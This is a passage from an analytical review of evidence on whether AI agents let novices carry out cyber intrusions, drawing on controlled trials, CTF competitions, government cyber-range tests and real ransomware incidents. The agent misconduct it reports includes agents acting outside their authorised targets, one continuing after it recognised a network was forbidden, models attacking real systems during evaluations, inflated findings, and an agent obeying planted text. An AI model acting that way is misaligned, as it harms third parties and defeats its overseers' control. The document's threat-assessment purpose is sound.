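Sperisen and colleagues then gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and model usage cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge.

The researchers concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now solve these challenges in less than an hour. That is an inference, because no novices took part in the retest. The people who ran it had designed or studied the challenges. They could leave their knowledge out of the instructions, but they still knew that every challenge had a solution and what a finished one looked like. They also stepped in when a process hung, whereas a novice might have thought the agent was still working.

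In at least one run, a model had another advantage over the human participants. The researchers saw it use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Real attackers could do the same on a network whose owner had not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

Even so, the retest shows that by April 2026 a publicly available agent could supply the technique and most of the troubleshooting for attacks that nearly all of the people in the trial had failed to complete. A person would no longer need those skills to complete an attack of this kind against a passive target. It remains uncertain how well a novice could do the rest.

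Because RAND changed both the model and the way of using it, two combinations remain untested.

| | A person carries out the steps | An agent carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2025 | Nearly everyone fails the harder chains | No RAND test |
| Models of April 2026 | No RAND test | The agent solves every challenge |

Knowing which change mattered more would help predict how well AI companies' controls can work. If better models explain most of the gain, a beginner with an ordinary chatbot might now do almost as well, and restricting agents would achieve little. If letting the model act explains most of the gain, even fairly old models could be enough for an intrusion once someone connects them to the right software.

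The security company Forescout made a similar change between two rounds of tests on whether someone with limited experience could use AI to find and exploit flaws. Its researchers used a chat window in the first round and let models run as agents in the second. According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, some public models could by then do the work without elaborate instructions, though false alarms were common and only a few models handled the harder tasks well. Forescout's results agree with RAND's, but they too combine the effects of a change of method and a year of progress in the models.

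### Keeping the model the same

A university hacking competition offers a better comparison. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied a 24-hour event with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The researchers also gave the challenges to four agent programs, each running the same three models.

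The best agent scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and used less than $100 worth of AI. Claude Code, the program RAND used, scored 4,600 with the same model and would have placed third.

Some participants in RAND's first experiment used Opus 4.1 as a chat assistant. In the university competition, the best agent program scored 4,300 points with the same model, enough for fifth place. This suggests that RAND's trial understated what the models of 2025 could do when they acted directly, although the two sets of challenges differed and the result does not show that Opus 4.1 would have solved RAND's harder chains.

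But the model mattered at least as much as the method. When the researchers ran the best agent program with Haiku 3.5, its score fell from 4,900 to 1,100. Averaged over the four programs, Sonnet 4.5 solved 49 percent of the challenges, Opus 4.1 solved 35 percent and Haiku 3.5 solved 15 percent. Agent programs that let the model use an ordinary command line and install what it needed did much better than those that limited it to a fixed set of tools.

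The agents' rankings slightly overstate their ability, because each agent had up to three attempts at every challenge and the second-place score was the best of 12 combinations of program and model. But the agents received only the descriptions and files that the students received, so expert hints cannot explain the results.

### What novices did with the help

The same competition is the closest available test of novices handing work to AI. Of the 41 students in the study, 22 rated their knowledge of the subjects involved as novice level or lower, and 17 had never entered such a competition. Tang and colleagues recorded 2,299 messages between students and the assistant.

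Before the event, most students expected to work by trial and error, and many expected to refine the AI's suggestions. During the event, they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. They generally still ran the suggested commands themselves and pasted back the output, so the assistant did not take over completely. The median time between a suggestion and the student's reply was 23 seconds, and students rejected fewer than 1 percent of suggested commands. The expert who had written the challenges thought students were doing little more than connecting the AI to the computer.

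Beginners did poorly under this arrangement. Among students with little experience of either the subject or AI, 85 percent solved at most one challenge. They gave the assistant too little information, and on harder problems they kept pursuing approaches that could not work. Some of the weakest teams submitted the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13 percent of the time, about half the usual success rate for students new to AI.

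Among students who knew little about security, those with more AI experience did far better. Of these, 91 percent solved more than one challenge, and 64 percent achieved a middling or high score. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. But they measured AI experience by how many security challenges a student had already solved with AI, so the better group had practised on similar problems and may have learned about security as well as AI. Both percentages also come from a small group, since only 22 students had low security knowledge.

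One complete beginner did well by asking for explanations and using them to write the next request. This student solved several challenges, finished second among those with no experience, and said afterwards that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

The students' results understate how much AI can help would-be intruders. The agents used the same models and beat most of the human teams, so much of what held the students back was how they used the models. They left out information the model needed, stuck with bad ideas and gave unhelpful instructions. An agent can look up missing information and write its own next instruction, so a novice using one doesn't have to guide the model well. That may help the novice more than any extra technical knowledge.

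Novices using agents would not necessarily match the agents' scores. The researchers had set up the programs, prepared the challenges in a suitable format and fixed the spending limits. A novice might interrupt an agent that was making progress, or let a stuck one keep running. In Schachner's *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), an undergraduate with no hacking experience used an agent framework to try to reach the standard of a national competition. But a case study of one student can't show how often beginners succeed, or how the student would have done without the agent.

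### Larger competitions and the problem of who brings an agent

Bigger events have larger samples, but less is known about the participants. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used human-supervised AI agents with 958 that did not, in a competition the training company ran in November 2025. On average, 43 percent of the teams with agents solved each of the easiest challenges, compared with 19 percent of the others. Across all teams and challenges, the solve rate was 3.2 times as high with agents as without, but among the top 5 percent of teams it was only 1.7 times as high.

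That pattern fits the idea that AI helps less skilled people most. But Hack The Box ranked teams by their results in the competition, not by their skill beforehand, so a team near the bottom may have consisted of experts who lost interest. Even among the 120 teams with agents, 33 solved nothing.

Teams also chose whether to use an agent, and stronger teams may have been more likely to do so. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that 17 of the top 25 teams at a later Hack The Box event used agents, while most struggling teams had none. Simply comparing teams with and without agents at such an event would mistake some of the teams' own ability for an effect of the agents. RAND's trial avoided this problem by assigning participants at random, so it remains valuable even though its models are out of date.

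Data on newcomers to a student competition avoid part of the difficulty. Carnegie Mellon University runs the competition, picoCTF, which drew 14,286 participants in 2026. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined active first-time participants. Between 20 and 26 percent of them solved at least one hard challenge in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and nearly half did in 2026. Almost one in four solved three or more in 2026, compared with 6 percent in 2021. Among American middle and high school teams, the share that solved a hard challenge rose from about one in five to one in two within a year.

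The organisers could not see who used AI, but they infer its use from the speed and timing of the change. The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes. They argue that the challenges had not become easier, that leaked answers would have produced a different pattern, and that a more talented intake would not explain why returning participants improved less than before. AI is the most likely cause, and if so, these figures are the best sign so far that beginners outside a laboratory can get results with AI that earlier beginners could not. However, not all first-time entrants are novices, and some may have practised elsewhere for years.

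A few participants did not check their agents' work, and the agents submitted invented flags they had found on outside websites. These participants had not known where the answers came from. Some contested their disqualification with the organisers, and others asked the organisers to have the false flags taken down.

### What a captured flag leaves out

The false flags point to one of the main limits of capture-the-flag challenges as evidence about intrusion. A competition immediately rejects a wrong answer, so even a person who understands nothing learns that the agent has failed, but an intruder in a victim's network gets no such check.

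A challenge also comes with a target, a promise that there is a way in, and usually a hint about where to look. For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular built ten challenges based on serious flaws found in real businesses and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents were highly proficient when directed to a particular task, but did worse in a more realistic version with less direction. A novice is poorly placed to supply the judgement needed to choose where to look.

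In one respect, challenges may make intrusion look harder than it is, because a competitor has to solve the assigned problem, while a criminal can abandon a difficult target and try another. An agent that succeeds against one neglected server in a hundred would do badly in a competition but could still be useful to a thief. RAND's easiest chain may therefore be a better guide to opportunistic crime than its harder ones, but the trial's result was least certain on that chain.

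Some of these limits matter less with the models of late 2026. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, was the first to complete both of the institute's practice networks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December two models had solved the institute's hardest practice network, which has no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". An agent that can find its own way in needs less direction, so it should matter less whether an expert or a novice instructs it. But these tests did not require a novice to obtain a model, aim it at a target or interpret the result.

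The absence of defenders remains the most serious gap. Nobody was watching the targets in either RAND experiment, whereas the attacker in Amazon's case gave up on well-defended targets. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, but acknowledge that these cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

A trial that settled the question would randomly assign novices to use an agent, a chat assistant running the same model, or only the internet and ready-made tools. The participants would set up the software themselves, attack a defended network, and decide without a scoreboard when they had finished. No one appears to have published such a trial. *Script Kiddie Uplift* compared novices with and without AI-written code, but the novices did not direct agents. *Beyond Automation* randomly gave people an agent, but they were experienced testers.

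## How much expert direction agents still need

*Beyond Automation*, published in November 2026, analysed every substantive instruction that 20 testers gave their agents during an eight-hour attack. Because the testers were experienced, the experiment can show what they had to do for their agents, but not whether a beginner could run one. Almost anyone could take the testers' place if they mostly told the agent to carry on, but a beginner would not know how if they mostly explained technical mistakes.

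### Forty testers, and one agent on its own

All 40 participants had worked on penetration tests, in which an organisation pays people to attack its systems. They started with one network address and a list of what they were allowed to attack. The practice network had four zones, and only the outermost was reachable from the internet. To get further, they had to break into a machine in that zone and use it as a route inward.

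The task was open-ended. Participants reported every weakness they could demonstrate, and experts scored each from one point for useful information to eight for complete control of a system. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person, on the same network with the same time limit.

| | Testers with an agent (20) | Testers without AI (20) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
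| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 | 3 | No |
| Actions outside the permitted targets | 505 in total | 8 in total | 73 |

The tester with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Every participant broke into something in the outer zone, so the groups differed mainly in how many people reached the internal network. Those who did found weaknesses on about eight systems each, with or without AI. This comparison is rough because only three people in the group without AI got that far, but it suggests that the agent helped people more with getting into the internal network, the hardest stage, than with finding weaknesses once inside.

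The agents also missed things that testers found without AI. A tester without AI got the highest score. Two testers without AI got inside through the gateway between the zones, which no tester with an agent managed to do. Of the 13 testers who got in with an agent, 12 entered through the same application. Together, the testers without AI found 16 weaknesses that the other group missed, 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

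### Why the lone agent stayed outside

Working alone, the agent did better than the average tester without AI but never reached the internal network. It spent its time on a web application that kept producing findings but no way in. When one tester's agent stalled on the same application, the tester moved it to a different one, and it reached the internal network from there. The lone agent needed to judge that another path was more promising, and its failure to get in was not due to a technical error.

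The researchers took this as a sign that getting deep into the network was still difficult without a person. But one run is weak evidence, since seven of the 20 testers with agents never got inside either. If the agent alone had the same 65 percent chance of success as the testers with agents, it would fail about one run in three.

The open-ended task may also have put the agent at a disadvantage. It was asked to find weaknesses, and finding 22 was a good result for that task. A thief who wanted a company's customer records would ask for them, and that instruction, which takes no expertise to give, might have been enough to make the agent look elsewhere.

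### What the testers told their agents

All 20 testers began by handing the whole job to the agent, but all of them later intervened. The researchers counted 1,131 interventions, with a median of 44 per tester, or about one every 11 minutes. One tester intervened eight times and another 182 times.

| What the tester did | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chose or changed the next step | 544 | 48% |
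| Restricted the agent or stopped it | 243 | 21% |
| Supplied information | 196 | 17% |
| Approved a proposal or let work continue | 193 | 17% |
| Asked for information or a check | 146 | 13% |
| Pointed out an error | 40 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some interventions did two things at once.

The testers seldom pointed out errors, either because the agents repaired most of their own technical failures or because the testers did not notice them. The first explanation would fit the idea that an agent takes over much of the troubleshooting. Nearly half the interventions concerned what to do next. They were most common after the first break-in, when the agent was trying to extend its access. Ransomware affiliates also had to rely on themselves at that stage.

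So judgement looks like the skill the agents lacked most. However, about two-thirds of the interventions did not change the agent's direction. The other third did, about 20 times per tester in eight hours, and some of those changes required much more knowledge than others.

One agent reported that it had run out of ways forward, but broke into the internal network after its tester told it to keep looking and search more widely. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. The first tester may have learned from experience to distrust such reports, but a stubborn beginner would have given the same instruction, and a few lines of code could give it automatically.

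More than half the interventions came when the agent had paused for a reply. It often described what it had found and what it might try next, and the tester chose. A beginner could also choose, though perhaps badly, or tell the agent to use its own judgement.

Other interventions did depend on expertise. One tester noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to find out why. The agent diagnosed the problem, changed its approach and took full control of an internal machine. A beginner would not have known how long the attack should take. Agents sometimes helped the testers too, as when one agent corrected a tester who had misread how the network was connected.

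The researchers sorted the interventions by purpose and effect, not by the expertise each one required. Their count therefore describes how these testers worked, and a beginner might have needed to intervene less or more. Testers who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. But success may have caused some of the interventions, because an attack that is going well produces more machines, passwords and choices to respond to.

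Letting an agent process more text may partly make up for a lack of guidance. One tester scored 135 points with 83 interventions. Another scored 126 with only 27, but that tester's agent processed about three times as much text. Two testers are weak evidence, but UK AISI found something similar when agents worked alone on its 32-step practice network. Letting a model process ten times as much text improved results by up to 59 percent and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

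In *Beyond Automation*, AI usage cost about 5 percent of what the researchers paid participants, or about $7 or $8 per tester. That price would not have deterred many people, and a beginner could afford to do several long runs and keep the best one.

### Did the less experienced testers gain more?

The study cannot show this, because the researchers did not compare gains across levels of experience. They had sorted the participants into four levels before pairing them. Each group of 20 had three people with extensive experience, ten who had regularly carried out tests independently, six with established hands-on experience, and one with only some practical project work. With one person per group at the lowest level, a comparison would have shown little about the least experienced.

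The median score was more than four times as high with an agent, while the top score was lower. This may mean that agents helped weaker testers most, but the evidence is weak. A low score on one network does not show that a tester is inexperienced, and the person who scored 158 without AI might have done even better with it.

### Agents that strayed

Testers had explicit instructions about which systems they could attack. Of the 20 testers with agents, 15 went outside those limits at least once, compared with two of the 20 without AI. Four testers accounted for 87 percent of the 505 out-of-bounds actions, so the total overstates how often a typical agent broke the limits. The median was between five and six such actions for testers with agents and zero for those without AI.

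In one case, an agent that was checking two permitted parts of the network discovered a third and began testing it without asking. In another, the agent listed a forbidden network among its suggestions and the tester picked it. The agent later recognised that the network was off limits but carried on, treating the tester's choice as permission. A third agent refused to leave the permitted area but left it later in the same run.

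These violations would not matter to a criminal, who has no permitted area, but losing control of the agent would. An agent that strays from its task can alert a security team, damage files the intruder hoped to sell, or attack a hospital when the intruder wanted a small business. These testers knew what a network scan looked like and still failed to keep their agents within limits, so a beginner would probably catch fewer mistakes. But nobody in the experiment faced any consequences, and a person risking prison might watch more closely.

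Stronger models have also acted without authorisation. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during UK AISI's tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents suggest that a more capable agent is not necessarily easier for an unskilled person to control.

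Testers with agents also submitted bad findings, though only somewhat more often than testers without AI. Experts rejected about a quarter of the 411 findings from testers with agents, because the evidence did not support them or because they repeated another finding. They rejected about 19 percent of the 139 findings from testers without AI. But some of the mistakes would have misled a beginner badly. One agent reported a suspected flaw as an account takeover, although it had never logged in to the account. One report attributed stolen passwords to the wrong machine.

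### How often practitioners step in

The same researchers surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, of whom 159 had used AI for it in the previous year. Most of these users relied on agents, and fewer than one in ten worked mainly through a chat window. When asked how much they had to intervene, 69 percent said at key decisions, 15 percent frequently, 3 percent continuously and 13 percent not at all.

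Sixty of the users normally gave the agent a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps. Of these, 46 still had to intervene. The other 14 had apparently found work that an agent could finish without direction.

The survey also suggests that users face different problems as they delegate more. Respondents could name up to two common problems. Among those who delegated whole goals, 18 percent named unreliable attack code, about half the share among other users. But 43 percent named agents exceeding their limits, compared with 6 to 26 percent in the other groups. Delegation itself may not have caused these differences, because people may delegate more when they have a better model or an easier job.

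These answers probably overstate how much direction a criminal would need. When the researchers asked respondents to imagine an AI that could do all the technical work, 85 percent still wanted a person involved. Two-thirds of them chose controlling risk as a reason, the most common answer, and 41 percent chose making decisions about the attack. Unlike a professional, a thief doesn't have to protect a client's business or prove every finding, and needs only one finding to be right. The respondents were also volunteers, almost all in mainland China, where the available models and rules differ from those elsewhere.

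### Stronger models on their own

The researchers chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for the agent partly because it rarely refused authorised security work. It was not among the strongest models of late 2026, and results from practice networks suggest that stronger models need much less direction.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured the change by testing successive models on the same 32-step network, called The Last Ones. With equal limits on how much text they could process, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. The best single attempt in that study reached step 22. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and sometimes completed all 32, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In May, a newer version completed both The Last Ones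 and the institute's other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this version finished The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one.

Results from other laboratories were more mixed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduced a set of practice networks in June, found that leading systems could break into realistic web applications, move through internal networks and alter their attacks to get past a machine's defenses. But the systems completed only some of the tasks.

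In December the institute reported results from a much harder network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Results reported | Model | Practice network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
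| May 2026 | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does commercially sensitive research. The institute spent five months building and securing it. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no planted way in. The models began with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

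*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents received only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier networks. It closely resembles what the testers in *Beyond Automation* supplied when they told their agents where to look next.

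The typical successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

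These results are hard to attribute to luck, unlike the single run in *Beyond Automation*. A model with an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt would succeed 12 times in a row only about 7 percent of the time.

A configuration mistake in the network weakens the comparison between the two experiments, because it let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. The lone DeepSeek agent failed to get from the outside to the inside. Models have done this on The Last Ones, which covers a whole attack, but that network was weakly defended and had a planted route.

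Zero Energy also had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. A real team would have a long time to notice an attack that takes 15 hours. The machines had automatic protection, but the institute had to switch off one of the Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was also smaller and tidier than most company networks and had no real users.

In OpenAI's own tests, experts supervised GPT-6 Astra for safety and checked its findings but were not allowed to suggest ideas or guide the investigation, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into a working attack, first succeeding after 29 hours. The browser version turned out to lack some of the protections in the public one. Experts had also chosen the target and provided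 its source code, which spared the model two decisions an intruder would face.

### Can judgement be delegated?

OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework, comes close to describing delegated judgement. A model can reach this level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI said before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule this out, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at its launch in November. Constantin reports that the UK institute considered its results for both models consistent with that level.

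The strongest models can therefore now judge for themselves which step to take next inside a network, at least when no one is actively defending it. Most break-ins are much easier than Zero Energy, so a beginner would not need all of that ability.

The tests leave other decisions to people, such as which company to attack, how much risk of detection to accept and whether to believe the agent's report. An agent can advise on each of these, but a beginner has little basis for knowing when the advice is bad.

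The tests also do not measure how much an expert would add. According to Zorz, the institute noted that a person steering the agent could improve its results, but it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Agents may stop needing expert direction but still benefit from it. In that case, they would lower the minimum skill needed for intrusion, while the best intruders, who know where to direct them, would keep much of their advantage.

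When *Beyond Automation* appeared in November, the conclusion that an agent needs a person to get deep into a network was already doubtful for the strongest models. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. But it disabled the safeguards on both Astra models for its tests, which ordinary customers cannot do. The DeepSeek agent seldom refused, so it may be a better guide to what a beginner could have used that autumn.

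How long the study's finding holds for beginners depends on when they can get a model as capable as Astra that will follow criminal instructions, either because they evade its safeguards or because someone releases an equally strong model without them. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardened network only seven months after reporting the first model to finish the weakly defended one. If freely available models improve at a similar pace, the need for an experienced tester at the keyboard could disappear within months.

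## Intrusions in which AI did much of the work

Attacks on real organisations involve things that most tests leave out, such as security staff who may respond and victims who may refuse to pay. But investigators rarely meet the attacker, so they have to reconstruct the attack and infer how much the person knew from logs, leftover files and the attacker's mistakes. The same questions therefore apply to each case: how skilled the operator was and how anyone can tell, which work the AI did and which a person did, what failed, and who is reporting it.

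### Amazon's case: 600 firewalls in 39 days

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, or a very small group, got into more than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries. A firewall controls traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The owners had left the firewalls' administration pages open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords. The attacker searched for these pages and tried common passwords, which worked about 15 times a day. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had used a flaw in the devices.

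The firewalls' settings contained more passwords and a description of the network behind each device. The attacker used these to enter internal networks, take control of several organisations' central account directories, and copy complete sets of login data. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Amazon considers this possible preparation for ransomware but does not report that any followed.

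Amazon had unusually good evidence about the attacker's skill, because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' settings and program code unencrypted on a server that anyone could open. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures, where victims had fixed the flaws the attacker tried to use, closed the necessary connections, or ran software that the attack didn't fit. The attacker described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". Amazon concluded that this person could run standard hacking tools and automate routine jobs, but could not repair a failed attack or think of another approach.

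The attacker used AI models from at least two companies. One model wrote most of the programs and drew up attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. The attacker asked another for help when stuck inside a network, and once gave it a full map of a victim's systems, with working passwords, and asked how to get into the systems not yet reached. Amazon thought the number and variety of programs would normally suggest a well-funded development team, although the programs failed in unusual situations.

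In Amazon's account, a person still carried out the plans, though this may understate how much the attacker delegated. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) mentions that attackers had previously used an agent framework in a campaign against the same make of firewall, but does not say whether that was the campaign Amazon described.

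The attacker was not a complete beginner. Amazon rated the attacker's skill as low to medium, and running standard tools inside a company's network takes some training. But Cybersecurity Dive's account of Amazon's findings treated the attacker's difficulty in adapting as "further evidence of their novice status".

Getting into the firewalls is also weak evidence that AI lowered the skill needed, because a simple script could have tried common passwords. The later takeover of several organisations' account directories is better evidence, because that job usually falls to the more capable members of a ransomware operation, and this attacker could not troubleshoot. But these networks may have been easy to take over. In at least one, the password for the most powerful account was either weak or the same as one stored in the firewall.

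Amazon found the AI's instructions technically accurate, but the attacker got stuck when a network differed from the plan. An agent might have worked around some of those differences, though it could not have used a flaw the victim had already fixed.

### JadePuffer

In Sysdig's case from late June 2026, an operator the company named JadePuffer delegated far more of the work to an AI agent. The agent entered through a known flaw in an internet-facing server that ran software for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services, then attacked its main target, a separate database server. Sysdig counted more than 600 distinct pieces of code that the agent ran.

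The agent made the 31-second repair after it created an administrator account for itself and could not log in. Twelve seconds after the failed login, it was testing two possible explanations at once. Nineteen seconds later it deleted the account and created it again by a different method, and 11 seconds after that the login worked. Sysdig argues that a person would have needed much longer to find the cause and write the fix.

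Two things besides speed suggested that a model was at work. The code was full of comments explaining the purpose of each step and which databases were worth most, which people seldom write in code they will use once. The agent also acted on plain-language text that someone had planted on the target, which a scanning program would have ignored. The planted text suggests that at least one of the machines was a decoy set up to record attackers.

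A person chose the victim and provided the servers, and may also have supplied the administrator's password that let the agent into the database. CyberScoop attributes the password to an earlier break-in, but Sysdig's own report says only that its origin is unknown. The origin matters for judging skill because stealing a password may take some ability that buying one does not.

Once inside, the agent encrypted 1,342 records that the victim's software needed to run, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so Sysdig concluded that even a victim who paid could not have recovered the records. The agent then deleted entire databases. According to a comment in its code, the attacker already had copies, but Sysdig found no evidence of any.

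The payment address was also odd because it is the one Bitcoin's documentation uses as an example. It would have appeared many times in a model's training data, but it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Either the agent made up the payment details and any ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the operator controlled that wallet. Sysdig could not tell which, because it could not see the operator's instructions.

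Aaron Walton of Expel objects in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) that the coverage lost sight of the operator, who "appears unskilled" and let the model encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the key. Walton also says the operator gave no bitcoin address, but Sysdig's report shows that the ransom note contained one, though it may not have belonged to the operator.

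Walton meant this as a reason not to panic, but if he is right that the operator was an amateur, the case is stronger evidence that agents lower the skill needed for intrusion. An amateur who used an agent to break into a neglected server and destroy a company's data might not have managed it without the agent, whereas the same intrusion by an expert would show little about what beginners can do. Walton's objection concerns the extortion, so it counts against Clark's claim about "a full ransomware operation" more than against the claim that agents make breaking in easier.

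The operator soon improved its methods. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that JadePuffer returned to the same server in July, after Sysdig had published its findings. It kept the same contact address but replaced its improvised encryption with a purpose-built program that targeted about 180 file types, including trained AI models. The program protected its keys in a way that would let the operator unlock a victim's files after payment. When the program failed to arrive on the server, the agent wrote a series of scripts, each correcting a fault in the one before, and had a working solution in less than six minutes.

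Clark thinks the operator was investing in reusable tools, which a hopeless amateur would be unlikely to do. But the operator might have bought the program or had a model write it, and Sysdig and Expel had just publicly explained what was wrong with the previous attack. It would be more worrying if an amateur fixed the problem by reading security blogs and asking an agent for something better than if JadePuffer had been competent from the start.

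Everything known about the attack itself comes from Sysdig, as Brandefense (2026), another security company, points out in its own analysis. Walton disputed the interpretation but not the facts, and had no separate evidence about the operator. In July, Clark told CyberScoop that Sysdig had not yet seen the operation hit other victims.

### The 3AM attack on British schools

Investigators know more about the operator's trade in the 3AM case, but less about the AI. 3AM is a ransomware group that works through affiliates. In September 2026, one affiliate attacked a group of British schools with linked networks. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 2026) describes the investigation by the security company Bitdefender. Despite its plural title, it covers a single attack on one British organisation.

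*3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) dates the first recorded activity to 10 September, when the attacker took stored passwords from the backup system. Over the following days, the attacker created two hidden administrator accounts and copied 40 files, mostly financial. On 19 September, the attacker connected three of the schools' separate account systems so that an account in one would work in the others. This took about three hours and gave access to 50 machines, of which the attacker encrypted 37. Bitdefender could not establish how the attacker got in.

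Bitdefender inferred the use of AI mainly from the attacker's timing. When a step failed on 13 September, the attacker retried it unchanged after 41 seconds, made one small change 49 seconds later, and 47 seconds after that had rewritten the whole step for a different tool. A person would normally take longer over a rewrite than over a small correction. Across nine retries, the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds regardless of how much had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Bitdefender believes a person chose each task and a model dealt with the failures.

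Other signs suggested that the attacker used a model. One request to the backup software used connection details that did not match the manufacturer's instructions, the sort of mistake that comes from writing from memory. The attacker's scripts also had numbered versions and labelled their output.

None of this shows that an agent was running the commands. Bitdefender never saw the attacker's computer, and Baciu acknowledges that a person may have been copying text between the victim's network and a chatbot. The 3AM attacker was slow enough for that, working several times slower than JadePuffer's agent, which made its attempts 11 to 19 seconds apart. In the university competition that Tang and colleagues studied, students who pasted commands and results by hand typically replied to the assistant within 23 seconds. The attacker could therefore have used a chat assistant without delegating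 in the strict sense.

Either way, the operator was not a novice. Affiliates need to know which systems matter in an attack, and this one targeted the backups early, found the financial files and saw the value of linking the schools together. Coker quotes Bitdefender as similarly saying that nothing in the attack "needed skill or spend that these attackers did not already have". Bitdefender also thinks the division of labour makes economic sense and expects more attacks like this in 2027.

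The case therefore fits the view that AI mostly helps people who already break into computers. The attack lasted nine days, but nobody knows how long this affiliate would have needed without a model, so how much AI helped is unknown.

### An agent's own account of an attack

*How AI Is Changing the Ransomware Kill Chain*, published in July 2026 by another security company, Northwave, describes a ransomware attack on an organisation's offices and several of its cloud systems. On a machine the attacker had used, investigators found reports, apparently written by Claude, that described the attack and identified the steps a Claude agent had carried out.

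The agent looked for weaknesses in the victim's public websites, found several ways in and used more than one. It took database passwords from the settings of the applications it broke into, and copied data out. Northwave found more than 50 scripts, all made within a few hours, and many contained the names and addresses of the victim's machines.

This thoroughness surprised the investigators. Ransomware criminals usually stop looking for ways in once they have a good one, because finding more doesn't earn them more money. The operator may have just let the agent keep searching, which would take no skill, or may have wanted several routes in case the victim closed one.

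Northwave says the AI did 95 percent of the attack but does not explain how it arrived at that figure. Much of the evidence consists of the agent's own reports, which can be wrong. The scripts on the victim's machines do confirm, though, that somebody produced a lot of tailored code very quickly.

The reports did not include the launch of the ransomware. Northwave suggests that either the model refused or the operator preferred to do that part by hand. If the model refused, its safeguards blocked the last stage after allowing nearly everything before it. A beginner would then have needed another way to encrypt the data, though by that time LockBit was selling ransomware for a few hundred dollars. Northwave does not say how experienced the operator was.

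### When the operator is skilled

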